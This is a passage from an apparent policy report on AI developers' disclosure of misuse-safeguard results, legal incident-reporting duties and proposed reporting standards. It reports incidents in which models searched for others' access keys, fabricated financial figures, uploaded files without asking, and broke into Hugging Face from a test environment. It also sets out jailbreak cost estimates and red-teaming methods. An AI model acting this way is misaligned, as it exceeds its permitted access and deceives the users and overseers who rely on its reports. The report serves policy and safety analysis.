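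The card also breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for publishing this, and expect it to find the cause and show improvement. They think other companies' classifiers probably have similar biases, but no one can check because those companies don't publish cards. As with Alder and Birch, the company that measures and reports a fault looks worse than competitors that report nothing.

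The results are for a fixed set of images from past cases, so they don't cover people who alter images to avoid detection.

### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

Developers also choose when to tell the public that something has gone wrong, apart from any reports the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a procedure with deadlines for these disclosures. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case and that safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer.

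The procedure covers misbehaviour by models, and the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with it were all of that kind. In one, a model that could not find the financial data it needed searched for other people's access keys and then made up the figures. In another, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. No customer was trying to cause harm in either case, so the incidents are not evidence about misuse safeguards. The earliest incident happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI made it public.

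Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Chen attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than OpenAI had expected and partly to things the company could do better. Many security experts argue that basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents.

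The deadlines leave OpenAI considerable discretion. Its staff decide which track a case belongs on, and security or legal obligations can delay the release of details. The company says it will lean towards disclosure when it is unsure how important an incident is, and employees who think it has wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leaders. If those leaders also decide against publication, outsiders may never learn of the incident.

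## What the law requires developers to disclose

OpenAI chose its own deadlines for disclosing incidents, but California and the European Union also set legal deadlines. Both require the largest developers to describe how they manage the most serious risks, but neither expressly requires them to publish how well their safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them. EU law comes closer because it requires developers of the most capable models to test those models under attack, though the detailed results go to a regulator.

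### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties related to safeguards apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

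A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. It also summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only the basic facts.

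The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include applying mitigations, reviewing before release whether they are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well the mitigations work. A developer can describe its approach to outside testing without saying what the testers found.

The transparency report must include the results of "assessments of catastrophic risks", but only those the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework makes red-teaming of the filters part of such an assessment, the developer must publish a summary of the outcome. If the framework relies on capability evaluations and promises "appropriate" safeguards, the developer can probably leave out attack results. In either case, the act does not require the developer to report an attack success rate, the hours spent on testing or a rate of false refusals, and a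 summary could be a single sentence saying that the safeguards were adequate.

A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. It is easy to prove that a developer broke a promise of 200 hours of outside red-teaming before every release, but hard to prove that it broke a promise of "rigorous testing." The act encourages disclosures that go beyond industry best practice but does not require them.

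Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of what they redacted and justify the redaction, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the bare label "Appendix redacted", which would probably need some explanation in a document that SB 53 requires.

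### What the definition of catastrophe leaves out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by both size and kind. The model must be foreseeably capable of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
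- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight condition excludes much misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write an exploit, checks the result and launches the attack is supervising the model, so the case appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack causes.

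| Example of misuse | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill hundreds | Yes | Listed kind of harm, above the threshold |
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model, causing $2 billion in damage | Yes | Listed kind of harm, above the threshold |
| The same attack with a hacker directing each stage | Apparently not | Meaningful human oversight |
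| Fraudulent letters from a fake bank | Almost never | A person usually directs the fraud, and losses are too small |
| Harassment or sexual images of children | No | Not a listed kind of harm |
| Political propaganda | No | Not a listed kind of harm |

Theft "by false pretense" is on the list, so a fraud committed by an unsupervised model could in principle count as catastrophic, but the losses would have to be enormous. The dating apps that Anthropic described in its September threat report reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Even if a court treated the whole scheme as one incident without human oversight, those people would have had to lose more than $40,000 each on average for it to qualify.

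Most of the cases in developers' threat reports fall outside SB 53's definition, so a developer could comply fully with the law and publish nothing about how its safeguards perform against the misuse that victims are most likely to face. There are reasonable arguments for a narrow law. The legislature wanted early warning of severe risks without burdening smaller companies, and fraud and harassment can already be illegal under other laws. A long list of harms might also have produced long reports that said little about any of them.

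The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is sensible because blocking a model from repeating a textbook prevents little harm. But the developer makes the first judgement about what counts as similar, and a model that assembles scattered facts into a usable plan may help a user more than any single source would.

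### Incidents that California does not count

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of the definition requires harm to have already happened. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Any harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. But a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

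Finding a jailbreak, even a universal one, is therefore not a reportable incident. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict exports of Fable 5 would not have required a report by itself.

Another gap became public in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. No customer had asked for the attack, so it was not misuse. But if a criminal used a model for a similar break-in, the law would not require that to be reported either, unless the consequences were far worse.

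The public does not see the reports that developers must file, because they are exempt from California's public records law. The same exemption covers the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. This may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers will not learn from it which developer's safeguards failed.

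### A system card compared with the statute

SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in a system card. Readers can therefore use Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to compare the legal minimum with what a relatively open company publishes.

| What SB 53 requires in summary | What the card contains on misuse |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Capability evaluations in biology and cybersecurity |
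| Results of those assessments | A finding that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon; a rating of the remaining risk as low but not negligible |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Three outside firms' attacks on the cyber safeguards, including about 74 hours by one firm |
| Other steps under the framework | Descriptions of filters and restricted access |
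| No express requirement | Attack results, false refusals, and tests on child abuse and influence operations |

Anthropic's card discloses much more about cyberattacks than SB 53 requires. Its robustness tests mostly concern people who use the model to attack computers, whereas the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. Anthropic could probably have legally left out much of its best evidence on safeguards.

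Biological weapons, by contrast, clearly fall within the definition of catastrophic risk, yet the card has no section on how well the biology filters work. This omission does not appear to breach SB 53, because Anthropic reported its assessment of the risk and the statute does not separately require a result for each safeguard, such as how long an expert would need to get past the filters.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This prohibition could deter exaggerated claims about safeguards, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters, which the company had not noticed, was still open when the act took effect. If Anthropic's documents implied that the filters covered more than they did, the exemption might protect the company, depending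 on whether it should have checked. The penalty for failing to follow a framework has no such exemption, so the wording of Anthropic's framework would also matter.

### Who checks the claims

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law's text fits this description less well on verification, because the state receives incident reports and summaries but the statute gives it no general right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

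An earlier version of the bill had stronger checks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a provision letting the attorney general issue regulations. They made these changes to address opponents' concerns.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is largely right, although the tips could be valuable. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let them raise concerns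 anonymously inside the company. An employee could, for example, tell the attorney general that a filter had been off for months, which an outsider could not learn from a system card.

### The European Union's private reports and public summaries

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a small company that trained a large enough model would also have to comply.

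Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for adversarial testing. Developers can use adversarial testing to look for dangerous abilities as well as ways around safeguards, so Article 55's general wording leaves room for weak safeguard evaluations.

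The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, is more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, with jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning as examples. Signatories must consider four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
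- harmful manipulation.

The cyber category has no exception for attacks that a person supervises, so it covers much more misuse than California's definition. The manipulation category concerns large populations and important decision-makers, so it could include a state propaganda campaign but would rarely include a letter from a fake bank.

Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The model report explains the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any available reports from independent outside evaluators. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a model report must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level.

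A developer could therefore report an attack success rate to the AI Office without disclosing it to the model's users. But the EU could require developers to publish such figures and let them keep the successful prompts private.

The Code also sets deadlines, from two to 15 days, for a first report of a serious incident. Developers have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report certain kinds of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code covers many more events than SB 53, since one death or one serious injury can be enough to require a report.

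### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

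The AI Office's power to evaluate a model is probably more important for safeguards than the fine. The office can demand documents under Article 91, and it can obtain access to the model and test it under Article 92. If it doubted a developer's robustness figure, it could try to reproduce the figure. Publishing the results would meet the fourth level of disclosure described earlier.

The AI Office may struggle to do this often. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to cover every provider of a powerful model in the EU, and testing one system thoroughly can take specialists weeks.

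The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers requests for information. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

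Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. He complains in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The article also describes a new EU ban, in effect from 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban covers a kind of misuse that SB 53 leaves out, but the public cannot learn from the ban alone how well a developer's safeguards prevent that misuse.

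### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

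The amendments brought New York's act close to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that legislators copied the framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. They also required a similar transparency report with each new model. New York will therefore have the same gaps on fraud, harassment and human-directed cyberattacks, and developers can probably use much the same documents in both states.

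New York is stricter about timing and supervision. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the department can write detailed rules. Those rules might specify what a summary must contain, but the department could not easily extend the act to kinds of harm the legislature left out.

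Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

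The audits check whether companies follow their own standards, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Such audits would help with a problem like Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because an auditor could check whether a filter was running where the framework said it would be. They would help less if the standard itself was weak. For example, if a framework promises only that staff will test the filters before release, an auditor can confirm the testing even if a specialist could bypass the filters in ten minutes.

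| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

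### Congress and the state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and much of the debate there is about whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court sets it aside.

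In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The draft would also create similar federal duties, with a definition of critical safety incidents that does not require anyone to have been harmed. Licensed outside organisations would assess every six months whether large developers' mitigations were adequate.

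The two sponsors followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before a House committee. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Developers in the top tier, which have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. The verifier would judge whether, with the developer's mitigations in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

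The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing a "cyber weapon", even when the model does not act unsupervised. This closes one of the largest gaps in SB 53, though the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion remains. An independent check on whether safeguards are adequate would also improve on the state laws.

The public might see little of it. The summary includes a duty to publish a redacted yearly compliance audit, but none to publish the verifier's judgement on mitigations. Developers could redact their transparency reports to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover almost anything about a filter. If the final law used that phrase without limiting it, developers might have a stronger legal basis for withholding attack results than they have in California.

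The FRONTIER Act would also take away state authority over the subjects it covers. The summary says that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could keep general consumer laws and rules on how people use AI. Supporters can fairly argue that one set of reporting rules is easier to comply with than four, and that the reports would be easier to compare. But states might no longer be able to require developers to publish safeguard results for catastrophic risks.

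Neither proposal is final. A Senate draft in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported.

### Can a state compel these disclosures?

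Developers could also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, governments have more freedom to make a company disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services than to make it express an opinion.

Two 2024 decisions show how this could affect AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California probably went too far by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to a law that made online businesses assess and report the risk that children would see harmful content on their services.

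A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about the dangers of its own product. California could reply that the risk of a biological attack concerns physical safety, not which speech a company should allow, and that developers choose the content of their frameworks themselves. This reply seems stronger for factual results of attack tests, such as "Ten testers spent 200 hours and obtained 31 of 50 answers", than for broad opinions about risk, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable". A law requiring such results might therefore be easier to defend on this point than one requiring only a general assessment.

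Developers can also challenge disclosure laws on trade-secret grounds. In December 2025, xAI sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 because that law lets developers redact trade secrets, but the same exception gives them a lawful reason to withhold details of their safeguards.

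## What a disclosure standard could ask for

Developers give several reasons for keeping results about their safeguards private, including trade secrecy. A disclosure standard could address many of these concerns by giving different readers different parts of a report. For example, the public could learn how long testers worked and how often they got past the safeguards, while only a regulator would see the attacks that worked. Researchers have already proposed most of what such a standard would need, but few of the proposals cover attacks on safeguards in detail.

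### The case for withholding

Security is the most serious reason to withhold details of safeguards. Someone who knows what a filter looks for and which products it covers can concentrate on the gaps, and a developer can't take back a detail once it is public. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends that they share details of their safeguards only to the extent that doing so doesn't make the safeguards ineffective.

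Attackers can learn a lot about a filter just by using the product, so developers should test their safeguards against people who know how they work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends giving red-teamers at least as much information as real attackers will have, including any description the developer plans to publish. The test results then already reflect what attackers could learn from that description. A developer that tests only against people who know nothing about the filter has more reason to keep the description secret, but its results are less reliable.

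Another worry is that a duty to publish test results could discourage careful testing, because the results could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. Suppose a bank customer loses money to a fraudulent letter and sues the developer whose model wrote it. The customer's lawyer could cite a report showing that testers had obtained such letters for 31 of 50 tasks. A developer that had never run the test would have no such report. The best answer is to require the test as well as the publication. Keeping results secret also gives limited protection, because American courts can usually order a company to hand them over.

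Without a requirement, companies will tend to publish the good results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Other industries have had the same problem. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

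Trade secrets deserve some protection, since a good filter is expensive to develop and a competitor could save a lot of work by copying its training data. That justifies keeping the method private, but it hardly justifies withholding test results, because nobody can rebuild a filter from knowing that it failed on 62% of tasks. A competitor could use the figure in its advertising, but that is ordinary competition, and customers might benefit from it.

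Published tests lose their value because a developer can train its model on the exact requests in them, which raises the score even if the model is no safer against other requests. This is a strong argument for keeping test prompts private, as MLCommons did with its jailbreaks while still publishing the results. But a developer can also run several private tests and report only the best result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore includes questions about unreported evaluations.

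### What each item gives away

The security argument is much stronger for some items than for others.

| Item | What an attacker could gain | What other readers learn | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Which product or subject is weakest | How often the safeguards failed in a particular test | Public |
| Hours of testing | A rough idea of the work involved | How hard the testers tried | Public |
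| Set of test prompts | Ideas for harmful requests | Whether the tasks were realistic and difficult | Vetted researchers, with a few examples for the public |
| Working jailbreak | Immediate use | Whether the reported break is real and whether a repair works | The developer and an official testing body |

A published success rate can direct attackers to the weakest product. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published estimates of what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and Grok on its weakest subject for $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

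Publishing this ranking probably helps customers more than attackers, because most customers will never test the safeguards themselves. An attacker could use the ranking to choose a model, but if a safeguard costs only $24 to break, an attacker can also discover that cheaply without the ranking. The Z.ai staff who gave up on Fable found less protected models by trying them.

Publishing a count of hours reveals even less. A low figure might encourage some people to try, but they wouldn't learn from it how to succeed. AISI's figure of six hours for GPT-5.5 and the 74 hours a contractor spent on Fable 5.1 are already public.

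The risk of publishing test prompts depends on the subject. A fraudster would learn nothing from a request for a letter from a fake bank, but a list of questions about biological weapons could reveal which steps experts consider most important. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out the dangerous parts of an example question if the rest still shows how difficult the task is. The case for secrecy is clearest for a working jailbreak, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits, which may never be possible for an open-weight model.

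The 2025 transparency index concluded that companies could disclose how they protect model weights from theft with little or no harm to security. If companies can safely describe how they protect their most valuable property, they can probably also describe safeguards against misuse, such as fraud filters. However, the companies disclosed which measures they had, not how long hired testers took to get past them. The finding is therefore better evidence for publishing descriptions of safeguards than for publishing the results of attacks on them.

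### Five steps from requirement to decision

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a procedure for producing results worth disclosing. It comes with a template, a list of concrete questions for developers to answer as they go. The five steps, applied to the fraudulent letters, are:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. For example, they must stop people with little technical skill and an ordinary account from getting usable letters from a fake bank.
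2. List the safeguards that should achieve this.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. It can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of requests or automated attacks, and can cover one safeguard or all of them together. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or check it.
4. Plan when to test again, and improve the tests as better methods appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it.

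A disclosure standard could ask developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and against which attacker, before they see the results. A developer that writes its requirement afterward can easily write one that its safeguards meet. Stating the attacker in advance also limits how much the developer can claim, because evidence about unskilled fraudsters would not support a claim about a criminal group with its own programmers.

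The procedure is mainly a guide to evaluation, and publication is optional. The UK AI Security Institute sees value in showing the final justification to outsiders for criticism and potentially publishing a redacted version, but it accepts that some details are too commercially sensitive to share with everyone involved. The five steps don't specify how strong a safeguard has to be. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later post by the institute, discusses what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk.

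### From hours of effort to expected harm

A disclosure standard could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers from AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, presents such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The attackers in this example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

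The calculation begins with the red-team curves described earlier, which plot answers obtained against hours spent. Account bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer doesn't enforce them in the main test. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get back in. A separate team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team could not try. The result is a curve, *E*(*r*), for the total time an attacker loses to the safeguards in getting *r* answers.

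Experts then estimate how many people attempt the attack each year (*a*), the average damage if one succeeds (*D*), and how long people keep trying before they give up, which they express as a distribution *f*(*t*). They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The chance of success differs between three situations. Call it *p*₀ with no AI assistant, *p*₁ with an assistant that has no safeguards, and *p*₂ with the safeguards in place. Experts estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁, using capability evaluations for *p*₁. The developer then works out *p*₂ by stretching the *p*₁ curve. If an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes *E*(*r*) longer:

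*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

The harm the assistant adds is the expected damage with safeguards minus the expected damage with no assistant. (The paper's printed equation for the situation with no assistant uses *p*₁, which must be a misprint for *p*₀.)

As an invented example, suppose that 20 people a year try, that each success causes $10 million of damage, and that half of the people give up after 60 days and half after 180. Each person makes two requests a day, and the red-teamers needed an average of half a day to get each answer past the safeguards. Making 180 requests would then take 90 days without safeguards and 180 days with them, so someone who works for 180 days gets only as far as they would have in 90 without safeguards. Suppose also that, without safeguards, a person has no chance of success after 30 days, a 2% chance after 60, 4% after 90 and 10% after 180.

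| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 180 days | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 | $1 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1.2 | $12 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 0.4 | $4 million |

The assistant would add $11 million a year to the expected damage if released without safeguards, and $3 million with them. A developer that had set its limit at $5 million could release the model only with the safeguards.

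An attacker might instead find a universal jailbreak after seven hours, as AISI's expert did with the better protected of two models. If it keeps working, the search delays the whole project by less than a day, and the expected damage returns almost to $12 million. The hypothetical developer therefore updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks. If it detects each jailbreak that quickly, the attacker can use it for only a day before having to find another. Publishing the hours needed to find a jailbreak is much more useful if the developer also publishes how quickly it detects and fixes jailbreaks.

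The developer also keeps testing after release, and lets its red-teamers look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough time to respond. But the simulated attackers were working on projects that take months, while a fraudster needs only one letter and a few minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

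Many of the inputs are guesses. The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and nobody has good data on how many people attempt a biological attack each year. If the true number is ten times the estimate, so is the expected damage. Developers should therefore publish what they measured, such as the number of answers obtained after each hour, separately from their estimate of harm. Readers who disagree with the guesses could then redo the calculation with their own.

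### Which proposals cover safeguards

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers regularly answer the 100 questions of the 2023 transparency index, which cover mitigations as well as capabilities. A developer could leave an answer blank because of cost, legal risk or competition, but it would keep the heading in its report and, where possible, explain the gap. This rule is worth copying, because without the heading readers may not notice that a subject is missing.

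The model for these reports is transparency reporting in social media, where Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has since fallen steeply. The companies also chose what to count and how, which made their figures hard to compare.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which legally requires platforms to answer set questions, produced better information. In its first report under the act, the social network X disclosed that it had over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English but at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish, a comparison it would have had little reason to volunteer.

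Bommasani and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy for the missing denominator in threat reports. Social media companies estimate how common hate speech is by having people check a random sample of posts, including posts that automated systems missed. AI developers could do the same with conversations. This could work for common kinds of misuse, but rare kinds would require a very large sample.

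STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. To meet it, developers state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the result is, and what score would have changed their conclusion. All of this has to be in one document, so readers don't have to search several system cards. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body such as AISI, which then vouches for it in the report.

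STREAM covers only benchmark tests, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting its criteria is not sufficient for a report on red-teaming. A developer could meet all 28 criteria without disclosing whether its safeguards work. But most of the criteria would work for a report on safeguards with little change, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to three reports from spring 2025.

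NIST's draft guide comes closest to covering attacks on safeguards. For each red-team exercise, it advises developers to record the goal, the testers' expertise, resources, access and time, and how far they succeeded. The guide also covers sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, which fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

However, these records are for developers to keep, and NIST gives developers considerable discretion over how much to publish. The guide is also voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since the second draft in January 2025.

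In 2026, alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out the minimum defences a developer should have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concerns models that companies use themselves, but its structure would also suit products. It proposes a public summary, a technical annex with prompts and scoring rules, and a confidential annex for regulators with the most sensitive material. Developers would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. The White House's voluntary framework tests the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government has kept the full terms secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the framework covers safeguards.

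There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations in response.

| Proposal | Capabilities | Safeguards | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Reports | Yes | Yes | Regular public reports |
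| AISI's five steps | No | Yes | Evaluation; publication optional |
| NIST draft guide | Yes | Yes, with details of testers and their access | Internal records and public reports |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological only | Only which ones were active during a test | Public reports |
| GovAI's common standard | Not the focus | Biological misuse | Evaluation and comparison |
| FAR.AI's minimal standard | No | Yes | A floor for strength, not a reporting format |
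| White House framework | Hacking | Not public | Voluntary government testing |

### A minimal report for one product

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the fraud example, publishes a report on its chat app. Most of the form below combines NIST's records of red-teaming with STREAM's rules on versions and uncertainty. The figures for the main test come from the earlier example of a well-documented filter.

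| Item | Alder's entry | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Chat app, version of 1 October 2026; results do not apply to the API | Public |
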